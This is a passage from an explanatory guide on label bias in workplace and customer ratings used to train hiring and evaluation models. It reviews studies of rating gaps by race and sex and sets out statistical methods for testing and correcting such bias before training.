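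Two details weaken the bookstore results. The students took the test for racial bias before giving their ratings, which may have alerted them to the purpose of the study and made them more careful in rating the Black employee. The researchers also seem to have used only one actor for each group, so if the actress happened to seem less helpful than the actor, the results would look like prejudice against women.

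Hekman and colleagues studied 66 golf clubs, where members rated the club rather than any one employee. Better-run clubs got higher ratings if few of their staff were nonwhite, but not if many were. The correlation between satisfaction and the share of nonwhite staff was slightly positive (0.08), and neither that share nor the share of female staff had a significant effect of its own in the full model. These results hardly support the statement in the paper's discussion that members' ratings were negatively associated with the presence of nonwhite and female employees, if it is read as a claim about averages.

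Studies of other services found a pattern similar to the bookstore study's, with similar doubts about the cause. *Gender bias in customer evaluations of service quality* used responses from 8,667 customers, who rated men higher than women. The gap seemed to shrink once the analysis adjusted for how fairly customers felt treated. That could mean that fair treatment affects ratings more than the employee's sex does. It could also mean that prejudice lowered women's ratings for both fairness and service quality, in which case adjusting for fairness hides part of the bias in the quality ratings.

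### What the platforms' own data show

For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected the profiles of 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, where people hire help for jobs such as cleaning and moving, and 9,788 on Fiverr, where people buy online services such as logo design. They paid people to judge each worker's race and sex from the profile picture, because customers see the same picture. Then they compared workers with similar experience and activity.

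On TaskRabbit, customers give a thumbs up or down. Hannák and colleagues found that white workers' ratings averaged 0.98 out of 1 and Black workers' 0.97, a small but statistically significant difference after adjustment. A difference of 0.01 can matter because TaskRabbit gave "Elite" status to very active workers with at least 98 percent positive reviews. The analysis adjusted for Elite status, which itself depends on ratings, so it may understate the gap. The researchers found no significant difference between men's and women's ratings.

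On Fiverr's five-star scale, the median rating was 4.8 for White workers and 4.6 for Black workers. The averages were further apart, at 3.3 and 3.0, but they probably count workers with no ratings as zero, since workers without a picture had a median of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. The gap in averages would then reflect a lack of customers as well as low ratings. Asian workers also got lower ratings than White workers after adjustment.

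Women on Fiverr got slightly higher ratings than men. The gap was largest in fields with few women, such as databases, where Hannák and colleagues suggest that women may need to be exceptionally good to succeed. Such selection can hide bias against women, because the women who remain can get higher ratings than men even if customers rate them lower than their work deserves.

Hannák and colleagues had no independent measure of how well anyone did the work, so they can't say how much of any gap in ratings comes from prejudice. Their data also excluded workers who had already closed their accounts.

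Another platform, a home-services company in the United States and Canada, allowed a better test because it changed its rating scale. Botelho, Jun and colleagues used its data in University of Toronto research on two-point scales, published in *Nature* in 2025. Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* reports 69,971 ratings, with an average of 4.79 stars for white workers and 4.72 for nonwhite workers. Because the company used ratings to set pay, nonwhite workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

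White workers were 3.9 percent more likely than nonwhite workers to get five stars, a difference of about three ratings in a hundred. If nonwhite workers had received four stars in those three cases, the gap in average ratings would have been only about 0.03 stars. The actual gap was 0.07 stars, so some of it must come from much lower scores, which hurt workers most when their average rating is near a cut-off.

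The company then replaced the stars with thumbs up or down without telling customers in advance, and the gaps in ratings and pay disappeared. Franklin reports that on the two-point scale, 95.9 percent of ratings were positive for white workers and 95.4 percent for other workers.

The disappearance of the gap doesn't prove that it was prejudice, because a two-point scale also hides real differences in service. But *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* also reports experiments in which people rated identical work by white or nonwhite workers, and bias was again stronger with five stars than with the two-point scale. The low ratings came more from people reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality. When told to consider only whether the work was good or bad, these people rated nonwhite workers more favorably even on the five-star scale.

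The researchers studied only male workers and ask others to replicate the result. TaskRabbit is a reason for caution, since it already used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and Black workers there still had slightly lower ratings. Training on earnings instead of stars could carry over the same bias, because the platform in the study calculated pay partly from ratings, even though earnings looked like an objective measure of performance.

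### Prejudice the company need not share

Dismissing drivers because passengers dislike their race is illegal, and employers have little room under US law to cite customer preference as a defense. Rosenblat and colleagues argue that a rating system can lead to the same dismissals without anyone at the company considering race. Prejudiced passengers give some drivers lower scores, and the company removes everyone below 4.6 under a rule that looks neutral, though it may neither share the prejudice nor know about it.

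"Discriminating Tastes" uses studies of bias in online markets and in managers' reviews to argue that Uber's passenger ratings may be biased. It does not claim to have shown that passengers rate minority drivers lower. That was an open question in 2016, and outsiders could not answer it because they lacked the ratings and the drivers' characteristics. A lawsuit over Uber's star ratings later brought the issue to court.

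A company can argue that customer ratings measure something it legitimately cares about. Some drivers say they keep their cars clean and stay polite because of the ratings. Rosenblat and colleagues take this argument seriously and add that a rating is supposed to record how satisfied the customer was, so a prejudiced passenger who gives three stars may be reporting his satisfaction accurately. If the target is customer satisfaction, there is no label bias, even when the gap between groups is large.

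This reply holds only if the company wanted to predict satisfaction whatever its cause, and Uber's conduct suggests that it did not. Passengers were giving drivers low scores when prices surged, and in some cities Uber told drivers it would ignore ratings from trips with high surge prices. Uber evidently wanted the score to reflect the driver's service, and drivers control neither the price nor a passenger's prejudice.

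Other complaints are harder to classify. If a driver speaks little English and goes to the wrong entrance, a passenger who takes off a star is rating the service, but immigrant drivers will lose more stars this way than other drivers. To measure how much of a rating gap comes from such trips, a platform needs records of what happened on them, such as the route and pick-up time, as well as the stars.

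## Testing ratings for bias before training on them

Developers who test for bias usually do so after training the model. They compare its predictions with the ratings of workers in the held-out test data, separately for women and men. If the ratings themselves are biased, this check can make the model appear to favor the group it harms.

### Why the usual check gives the wrong answer

In the worked example, managers rate women 0.4 standard deviations below equally good men. The table sets average true performance at zero for both groups. When the inputs explain 25 percent of the variance in sex, the model lowers the average woman's score by 0.25 and the average man's by 0.15.

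| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average true performance | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating | −0.40 | 0 |
| Average score | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Score minus rating | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Score minus true performance | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The model scores women 0.10 lower than men, even though the two groups' true performance is equal. Yet it seems to favor women when its scores are compared with the ratings, because it over-predicts women's ratings by 0.15 and under-predicts men's by 0.15.

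Adjusting the scores to pass the check makes the bias worse. If the builder lowers women's scores by 0.15 and raises men's by 0.15 to match the ratings, she restores the full penalty of 0.40. If the inputs reveal sex completely, the scores already match the ratings in both groups, so the check finds no problem even though the penalty is at its largest.

Industrial psychologists have long run a similar check on selection tests. They fit a separate line for each racial group to predict job performance from test scores, and call the test biased if the lines differ. Rotundo and Sackett (1999), in *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction*, note that this research assumed the performance measures, mostly supervisor ratings, were unbiased. They repeated the comparison using ratings from supervisors of the employee's own race and again found no predictive bias against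 Black employees. This makes favoritism by White supervisors a less likely explanation for the earlier results, but the comparison would not detect a prejudice that Black and White supervisors share.

Some software looks for wrong labels by training a model and flagging cases where its predictions disagree with the labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests this approach on medical and other images, and reports that it becomes less sensitive when the model learns the systematic errors. The same would happen with ratings. In the example, women's ratings average 0.15 below the model's predictions, which the software could flag as a sign that the ratings are too low. But under the usual check, the same gap counts as favoritism toward women. Nothing in the ratings or the inputs shows which interpretation is right, so the builder needs other evidence.

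### Comparing ratings with a direct measure

The most informative evidence is a second measure of the same workers' performance that doesn't depend on the manager's opinion, such as sales or the result of a work sample. The builder fits

rating = a + c × direct measure + g × G

where G is 1 for women. A negative g means that women get lower ratings than men with the same measured performance. She should also fit c separately for each group, because ratings that respond less to women's performance can harm good women even when g is zero.

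Schools are a convenient place to run this test because pupils take exams. Beg, Fitzpatrick and Lucas (2021) compared how much individual teachers in Ghana raised pupils' test scores with their principals' opinions of them. Women raised scores more than men did, yet principals were 11 percentage points less likely to rate a woman as effective, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Gender Bias in Assessments of Teacher Performance*. Sales records served the same purpose as test scores in Benson and colleagues' study of a retail chain.

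Workers' ratings of themselves can't replace the direct measure. Beg and colleagues point out that disagreement between an employee and a supervisor isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser's *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted* found that managers at a multinational company rated people of color lower than White employees, and that women of color gave themselves the lowest ratings of all. If the two ratings match closely, both could be fair or both could be too low. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Why self appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, one of the researchers said they had told the company that they couldn't prove bias without objective performance data, but that the pattern should give it pause.

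Noise in the direct measure can make fair ratings appear to penalize a group. Suppose ratings are perfectly fair, women perform 0.3 standard deviations below men in some job, and 30 percent of the variation in sales within each group is luck. The equation then corrects for only 70 percent of the real difference and shows a penalty of 0.09. If women perform better than men, the same noise hides part of a real penalty. The distortion disappears when the groups perform equally well on average. Otherwise, the builder has to estimate how noisy the measure is and correct for it.

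Many jobs have no count of output, but an employer can ask experts to reassess a sample of workers from written evidence with the names removed. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes methods from a large technology company, uses expert judgments in this way to check reviewers who decide whether online posts break the rules. It estimates how much evidence the reviewers require before deciding that a post does. It warns against simply comparing error rates, because easy cases dominate them.

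The method also works for managers' ratings. In this invented example, managers decide whether each worker is "promotable", and the experts consider 30 percent of each group promotable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Workers the experts reject but managers call promotable | 10% | 5% |
| Workers the experts approve but managers reject | 20% | 32% |
| Separation between the two kinds of worker, as managers see them | 2.1 | 2.1 |
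| Chance of being promotable at which managers say yes | 41% | 60% |

The method assumes that a manager's impression of a worker follows a bell curve, with a higher average for promotable workers, and that the manager says yes when that impression exceeds a threshold. The two error rates determine the threshold and the separation between the curves, in standard deviations. Here managers distinguish good workers from bad equally well in both groups but demand more evidence from women. If the separation were smaller for women, the cause would be harder to establish, because managers might judge women less carefully or the women's work might be harder to judge.

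The result depends on the experts being fair, just as the sales comparison depends on sales being a fair measure of the job.

### Asking a second rater

Without a direct measure, the builder can compare two raters' scores for the same worker. To test for racial bias, she needs workers rated by both a Black and a White supervisor. For each worker, she subtracts the White supervisor's rating from the Black supervisor's, then compares the average difference for Black workers with the average for White workers. If White supervisors rate everybody 0.2 lower, that difference cancels out in the comparison, but it remains if they rate only Black workers lower.

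In the army study by Pulakos and colleagues, each soldier had one Black and one White rater for the analysis of race, and one female and one male rater for the analysis of sex. The results were similar to those of the ordinary comparison, in which different raters assess different people.

As in the studies of Black and White supervisors, a difference between two raters' ratings doesn't show which rater is right, and raters who agree may share a prejudice. Two supervisors may also see different parts of a person's work, so the builder should compare raters who saw similar parts of it.

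### Following workers who change managers

Most firms have only one rating per worker per year, but over several years many workers change managers. A builder who has each year's rating, the manager who gave it and the worker's gender can compare how men's and women's ratings change when they move between the same two managers.

Suppose men's ratings rise by 0.1 on average when they move from manager A to manager B, and women's rise by 0.4. The rise of 0.1 may mean that B is more generous. The extra 0.3 for women suggests that A penalizes them more than B does, but it doesn't show how large either penalty is. A's could be 0.3 and B's zero, or A's could be 0.7 and B's 0.4. A penalty that every manager applies lowers a woman's ratings wherever she works, so it looks like lower ability.

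Managers can also change how well people work. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) analyzed ratings from 2004 to 2014 at a Scandinavian service firm with about 13,000 employees. Moving to a supervisor one standard deviation more generous raised a worker's rating by 30 percent. The generous supervisors' teams also did better on objective measures, and the firm paid those supervisors more. Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that high raters are at least partly better managers, rather than just more lenient ones. Similarly, women's ratings might rise more than men's under B because B gives women better assignments than A did. The model's builder should therefore check whether output changed along with the ratings.

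A test for bias needs to compare the gap between men's and women's ratings under each manager, not just women's ratings. In the 2022 draft of their study, Benson and colleagues report that female managers gave both men and women lower potential ratings than male managers did, but that the gap between men and women was smaller. A firm that looked only at women's average rating could wrongly conclude that female managers were harder on women in particular.

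Old ratings can carry bias into new ones. When managers in the study by Kristal and colleagues could not see employees' self-ratings, the gaps by race and sex stayed the same because managers relied on the previous years' ratings. A new manager who relies on old ratings will reproduce the old manager's penalty, so changing managers will seem to make no difference. The first rating after a move is therefore weaker evidence than later ones, unless the firm hides the worker's past ratings from the new manager.

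Workers also move for reasons related to their ratings, such as a quarrel with the manager. Moves that happen because a manager retires or the firm reorganizes are safer to use.

### Rating identical work under different names

An employer can test ratings for bias without knowing true performance by running an experiment in which raters judge the same work and only the author's name changes. The employer needs a realistic sample of work and enough raters to assign at random to each version. If average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

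David Quinn, an education researcher, describes such an experiment in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He showed 1,549 American teachers a second-grader's handwritten account of his weekend. The boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other, to suggest a Black or a White author. About 35 percent of teachers rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with about 30 percent for the Dashawn version.

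Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes by asking them directly and with a timed word-sorting test. Neither measure predicted which teachers graded with more bias, although only 675 had valid results on the timed test. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that it can find biased raters by testing their attitudes instead of their ratings.

The design's main weakness is that raters judge strangers, with nothing at stake. *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers* (Brown, 2026) reports a field experiment with 2,000 employees in 150 schools in Pakistan, which randomly varied how often managers observed an employee and whether evaluations affected pay. A summary of an earlier version, Beaconhouse's *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*, reports no bias against women when pay was not at stake, whether managers evaluated real employees or descriptions of fictional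 teachers. When evaluations determined raises, women got 10 percent lower raises than equally productive men. A firm that runs the name experiment as a training exercise could find no bias even if its managers penalize women in the reviews that set pay, which are the reviews it would use to train its algorithm.

### Comparing vague and specific criteria

If managers fall back on stereotypes where the instructions are unclear, the rating gap between groups should be larger on vaguer criteria. The builder can test this with existing data if the rating form has several questions. She ranks the questions by how clearly they define good work, ideally before looking at the results, and checks whether the gap grows as the questions get vaguer.

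Quinn's teachers graded the same text a second time with a rubric. It covered only how well the child had recounted an event, and it described each of its four levels. This time, about 37 percent of the teachers gave each version one of the top two levels. The gap disappeared although the text had not changed, so a difference in quality can't explain it. But every teacher used the vague scale first, and that scale had seven levels instead of four, so the rubric's clarity may not be the only reason.

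In a firm's own records, different rating questions usually cover different work. At the retail chain, potential was the vaguer of the two scales, and women's low ratings on it could also have arisen because women were better at their current jobs but less suited to higher ones. Benson and colleagues needed the later ratings and the sales data to argue against that explanation. A gap that widens on vague questions is a good reason to run one of the other tests, but it doesn't measure b.

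### What a study of graders found

Some vendors hire people to grade recorded interviews and train a model on the grades. In a 2022 Brookings Institution working paper, *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues studied whether graders' personalities affect such grades. The interviews came from the testing firm Aspiring Minds. Two of the five researchers worked there, and the firm had a chance to review the paper.

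The study used 100 interviews. The researchers recruited 926 graders in the United States through an online marketplace and 1,133 in India who had experience in human resources. Only 317 of the Indian graders passed the attention checks, but the researchers kept those who failed and say that the results did not differ. Each grader assessed three randomly chosen applicants from a transcript, a sound recording or a video, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire each one. The graders also answered questionnaires about their personality and politics. The published analysis covers only the sound and video versions.

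Indian and American graders gave higher scores if they trusted their feelings, insisted on finding the best option or thought their own culture superior. Among Indian graders, stronger supporters of women's rights gave lower scores. The paper reports in one place that American graders who were good with numbers gave higher scores, and in another that they gave lower scores.

Most of these results concern leniency, which adds only noise if graders see applicants at random. A grader's trait creates bias only if it changes the gap in ratings between groups of applicants. Teodorescu and colleagues report one clear case, in which the effect of cultural elitism among Indian graders depended strongly on the applicant's sex. They did not find this among American graders.

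The paper also concludes that the model corrects human biases, but its evidence doesn't support this. The researchers subtracted each human score from the model's score for the same applicant and found that graders' traits had the opposite effect on this difference from their effect on the human scores. This was bound to happen because the model's score doesn't depend on who the human grader is, so a trait that raises the human score by one point lowers the difference by one point. A model that had copied the average grader's prejudice exactly would give the same result.

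Their fairness check has the flaw described at the start of this section. They treated the human scores as the truth and found that the model's errors favored women in every condition. This could mean that the model really favors women, or that the human raters penalized women and the model learned only part of that penalty. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data on how the applicants later performed.

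Aspiring Minds had screened the graders who supplied its original training data. It used at least three for each video and removed graders whose scores correlated too weakly with the others' or differed too much from them on average. This screening makes the labels more consistent, but it keeps any prejudice that most graders share and may remove a grader who doesn't share it.

### How much bias would change the conclusion

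Even after several tests, a builder will know b only roughly. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how large the label bias would have to be to overturn a finding about the model.

In the worked example, the model over-predicts women's ratings by 0.15 and under-predicts men's by 0.15, so women appear to have an advantage of 0.30. If managers underrate women by b, the real advantage is 0.30 − b. The conclusion reverses if b is more than 0.30, which is three-quarters of the 0.40 gap in ratings. A builder may be able to judge whether that is plausible without knowing b exactly.

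In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this kind of analysis for yes-or-no labels. They studied tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The label is a new arrest, so it misses people who reoffend without getting caught. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants and missed some White reoffenders.

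One such tool, COMPAS, had seemed well calibrated, meaning that defendants of both races with the same score were rearrested at the same rate. If the records missed reoffending by just 4 percent of White defendants, the tool might not be well calibrated, and at 7 percent it could not be, no matter which defendants' reoffending was missed. Missed reoffending can also make a well-calibrated tool look biased. A tool built on Pennsylvania data seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders, but it could be well calibrated if the records missed reoffending by 3 percent of them.

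The same arithmetic works for hiring. Suppose managers labelled 200 of 1,000 women "good", and the model selected 100 of those 200. It also selected half of the men labelled good, so it seems to treat the sexes equally. But suppose managers had wrongly labelled another 50 good women "not good". The model missed 150 of 250 good women, or 60 percent, if it rejected all 50, but only 40 percent if it selected them all. Mislabelling just 22 good women, about 2 percent of the 1,000, could open a gap of five percentage points between women and men.

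Fawkes and colleagues automated the method, so users don't need to work out a new formula for each case. The user draws a diagram of what influences the true outcome, the recorded label and the prediction, then sets a limit on the probability that the label and the true outcome differ. A program searches for the smallest and largest unfairness that fit the data. The user raises the limit until the range is too wide to be informative.

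They tried this on 14 datasets often used in fairness research, with three common types of model, each trained to meet a particular fairness standard. Small amounts of label bias often made the original result meaningless. The most fragile standard was predictive parity, which requires that the people selected from each group succeed equally often. Equalized odds, which requires that groups have equal rates of wrongful selection and equal rates of wrongful rejection, was also fragile. In a test on the Adult census data, with at most 5 percent of labels wrong and 5 percent of people missing, the worst case for equalized odds was as unfair as the measure allows.

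Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, was the most robust. Selection rates don't depend on labels, so an employer can calculate an impact ratio correctly even if every rating is wrong. But the employer can't tell from the ratio whether a gap in selection rates comes from biased ratings.

These are worst cases, which assume that the errors fall where they do the most damage. Extra assumptions narrow the range, sometimes too much. In the hiring example, if managers overlook good women regardless of anything that affects the model's prediction, the model must have missed half of the overlooked women too. The apparent equality is then real, however many women were overlooked. Fawkes and colleagues prove this, and warn that such an assumption can give false security if it is unrealistic. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others one at a time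 to see which one drives the result.

### How many people a test needs

Small firms will often fail to detect bias because they have too few people. Quinn's results show how many raters an experiment with names requires. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

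The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With p₁ = 0.35 and a difference of 4.7 percentage points, Quinn's more exact figure, p₂ is 0.303. The top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.439 = 3.44 and the bottom is 0.0022, so each version needs about 1,560 teachers, or 3,100 in all. Quinn had half as many, so a repeat of his experiment at its original size would have only about an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one he found.

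The number of people needed in each group to detect a gap in average ratings is about 15.7 divided by the square of the gap, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a gap of 0.28 takes 200 people per group, and detecting a gap of 0.10 takes 1,570. Using two raters per worker helps somewhat. If their ratings correlate at 0.65, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,100 Black and 1,100 White workers, each rated by both a Black and a White supervisor. Few employers have that many workers with both ratings.

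With 200 people in each group, a firm's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a result of zero is compatible with a penalty of about 0.2. The firm should report the whole range instead of saying that it "found no bias", so that the builder can use the range in the sensitivity analysis.

An employer that can afford only a few expert assessments or work samples may learn more from them by also using its other records. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) combines a small set of cases with known outcomes and a large set without them, using a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes. In two audits of medical data, this cut the variance of the fairness estimates by about half, as doubling the number of known outcomes would. Filling in the missing outcomes with the ratings themselves would put the suspected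 bias back into the test.

### When group membership is missing

All of these tests except the experiment with names require knowing each worker's group. *Fairness On The Ground* reports that internet platforms may ask for age and sex but rarely collect race, ethnicity or religion, and that the missing data has sometimes made an analysis impossible. Even when a company asks, some people decline to answer or make mistakes.

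Some analysts guess group membership from other information, such as names. If the two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for 10 percent of each, the measured gap shrinks to 80 percent of the real one, because each guessed group contains some people who belong in the other. A real penalty of 0.10 then looks like 0.08, and the number of people needed to detect it rises from 1,570 to about 2,450 per group.

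The analyst can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.8, but only if the wrong guesses are unrelated to the ratings. They may well be related, because a program that guesses race from names will correctly identify Black workers with distinctive names more often than other Black workers, and managers may also rate those workers with distinctive names more harshly. The measured gap could then be too large. *Fairness On The Ground* treats the effect of such related errors as an open question. A voluntary survey of even part of the workforce would help, because the analyst could compare the guesses with people's own answers and see whether the errors vary with the ratings.

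## Replacing or correcting a biased rating

A builder who finds bias in the ratings can instead train the model on sales, output or another record that doesn't depend on a manager's opinion. Few jobs produce a good record of that kind, and managers can influence most of those that exist. Without such a record, the builder has to collect better ratings or correct for the bias in the old ones during training. Every such correction depends on an assumption about what form the bias takes.

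### What direct measures leave out

| Measure | What it leaves out | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Quality, help given to colleagues | Managers give some workers easier tasks or better equipment |
| Sales | Work that produces no sale, such as training newcomers | Territories, shifts and customers differ |
| Errors | Speed, difficulty of the work | Supervisors check some workers more often |
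| Retention | How well the person works | Biased dismissals, hostile workplaces |
| Hours | What the person does in them | Managers hand out the shifts, and duties at home differ |
| Work sample | Effort and reliability over a year | Graders may know whose work it is, and some workers get more practice |

Sales figures depend heavily on where a person sells. Suppose a good territory brings in 100 orders a month and a poor one 80, and a firm gives good territories to 60 percent of its men and 40 percent of its women. Men will average 92 orders and women 88, even if they sell equally well. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) note in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that judging hospitals by deaths or readmissions similarly penalizes those that serve poor or non-White patients.

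The firm can reduce this bias by comparing each person's sales with a goal for the territory. The retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied did this with sales per hour. Someone outside the team should set the goals, because a manager who gives women the poor territories could also give them goals that are too high.

Error counts depend on how many orders a supervisor checks and how he chooses them. If two packers each make mistakes in 4 percent of their orders, and a supervisor checks 300 orders from one and 150 from the other, the records will show about 12 errors for the first and 6 for the second. Dividing by the number of orders checked corrects this only if the supervisor picks orders at random. If he checks orders because they look suspicious, or because he distrusts the packer, the rate will still be distorted.

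Retention is easy to record but is a weak measure of performance, since a mediocre worker may stay for years. It also includes dismissals, which reflect the bias in the reviews that led to them. A builder can leave dismissals out and predict only who quits. This removes the manager's decision to dismiss, but the manager's behavior still affects the data because people quit managers who treat them badly.

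Hours worked have a similar weakness wherever managers set the schedule, because a part-time worker who wanted 30 hours and got 18 looks less committed than she is.

Work samples avoid most of these problems, because everyone can do the same task and graders don't need to know who did it. In McKay and McDaniel's data, though, the racial gap was larger on work samples than in overall ratings, so a firm that switches from ratings to work samples may widen the gap in its labels. If the sample closely resembles the job, the firm could also give it to applicants, or at least to those on the short list, and would then need a model less.

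### When a manager lowers the output itself

Even an accurate count can reflect a manager's prejudice. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied cashiers at a French grocery chain. The cashiers were new hires on six-month trial contracts at 34 stores, according to NBER's *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017). They worked with different managers on different days, on schedules that were close to random, so the biased managers had not ended up with the weaker cashiers. The researchers measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair words or names with good and bad qualities.

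On days with biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers showed no such pattern. Biased managers seem to have caused this more through neglect than harshness. They interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average, but minority cashiers significantly outperformed majority cashiers on days with unbiased managers. An employer that compared only the averages would have seen no sign of the managers' bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that minority cashiers scan 21 items a minute under unbiased managers and 19 under biased ones, and work half their shifts with each. Their average is 20, the same as the majority's. A model trained on that average would underestimate similar applicants' speed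 under an unbiased manager by one item a minute.

The averages may be equal because the chain held minority applicants to a stricter standard, having seen minority workers do worse under biased managers. If so, strict hiring hid the effect of biased management, much as it can offset biased reviews.

David Quinn's grading experiment gives some reason to doubt the test of managers' attitudes, because a similar timed test did not predict which teachers graded with more bias. But those teachers graded one text by a child they had never met, while the effect at the grocery chain seems to have come from daily contact. The near-random schedules are strong evidence that the managers made the difference, though only for inexperienced cashiers at a single chain.

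Firms that rotate staff can use the same design to get better labels. They need to record which manager was on duty for each shift and check whether the gap in output between groups widens under particular managers. The builder can then leave those managers' shifts out of the labels. This fails if all the managers neglect the same group, because no unaffected shifts remain.

### What happened when a health-care algorithm got a new target

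The best-measured example of replacing a target comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to pick patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for its program.

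The software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than equally ill White patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The software therefore scored them too low, even though race was not an input. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

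The usual check showed almost no bias, because Black and White patients with the same score later had about the same costs. The software predicted costs well, but the problem was using cost as the target.

The researchers then trained three models that differed only in their training target. The table describes the top 3 percent of patients under each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
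|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost. All three targets had seemed reasonable, and their predictions were highly correlated.

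The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess to 7,758, or by 84 percent. When the study came out, the manufacturer had tested this version but not yet put it into use. (The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of the program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until those at the cut-off were equally ill.)

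Counts of chronic conditions may also be biased, since a doctor has to diagnose them and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits. But missed diagnoses would mean the true gap was larger than the measured one. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

Human review corrected much less of the bias than the new target did. Doctors could also enroll patients with lower scores, and 19.2 percent of the people in the program were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 percent. An employer that relies on recruiters to notice and correct a biased score may also see little improvement.

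Hospitals' records already contained a more direct measure of what they wanted to predict, which most employers lack. An employer with one decent measure can still compromise, as the manufacturer did, by combining it with the ratings. Suppose sales are an unbiased measure, ratings penalize women by 0.40 standard deviations, and the two correlate at 0.4 within each group. Averaging them halves the penalty to 0.20, but the average also varies less than either measure, so the penalty is 0.24 of its standard deviation. The combined label keeps more than half of the bias, along with whatever the ratings record about the parts of the job that don't produce sales.

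### Collecting better ratings

When opinion is the only available measure, the rating form is the easiest thing to change. A form can describe the behavior that earns each score, such as "answers customers' complaints within a day", instead of asking for a number from one to five. Quinn's grading experiment, in which the racial gap disappeared when teachers used a rubric, is the best evidence that this helps. But the rubric also had fewer levels, and the change from five stars to a thumbs up or down suggests that having fewer levels may help on its own.

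A rating form can describe behaviors clearly and still lead to unfair ratings. For example, a form might reward visible passion for the work, but evaluators read the same passion differently in men and women, according to the study of "high potential" employees by He, Jachimowicz and Moore. The builder should drop from the form any behavior that the job doesn't require.

Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share. If any two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.65, averaging four supervisors' ratings removes much of the noise and shrinks the standard deviation by 14 percent. A penalty of 0.40 standard deviations that all four share stays the same size in points, so it equals 0.47 of the new, smaller standard deviation.

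Statistical methods for combining several people's labels don't correct a prejudice that the raters share. Li and colleagues point out in their work on label bias that these methods assume raters' errors take a restricted form, such as random noise, which excludes shared prejudice. Some of the methods estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to the better ones, so a rater who doesn't share the prejudice will look unreliable and count for less.

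Choosing raters who are unlikely to have the same bias helps more. If White supervisors underrate Black workers by 0.10 and Black supervisors rate them correctly, averaging one rating from each halves the penalty. If both groups of supervisors underrate Black workers, the average keeps at least the bias the two groups share.

In rater training, managers usually score sample cases and compare their scores with an agreed standard. This should bring the scores of harsh and generous managers closer together. Whether it reduces a gap in ratings between groups depends on the standard, and a firm will struggle to find out. Detecting a gap as large as the one in Quinn's experiment takes about 3,100 raters. Showing that training removes that gap would take about 12,500 raters if each judged one piece of work, because the gap must be measured among both trained and untrained raters, and the uncertainty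 in the two results adds up.

A separate rating that has no effect on pay may be more promising. In the field experiment in Pakistani schools, managers penalized women only when evaluations determined raises. An employer could ask managers for a second, confidential rating, hide last year's scores from them while they complete it, and use it only to train the model. Evidence from one school system is limited, and managers may take less care over a form that affects nobody they know. The employer can check whether the second rating is more accurate by comparing both ratings with a direct measure of performance for a few workers.

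New rating forms improve only the ratings that managers write from now on, so a firm that wants a model this year has to use the old ratings, corrected or not.

### Reweighting past workers

Reweighting keeps each label unchanged but changes how much each worker counts in training. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) developed a version for yes-or-no labels, such as "good" and "not good".

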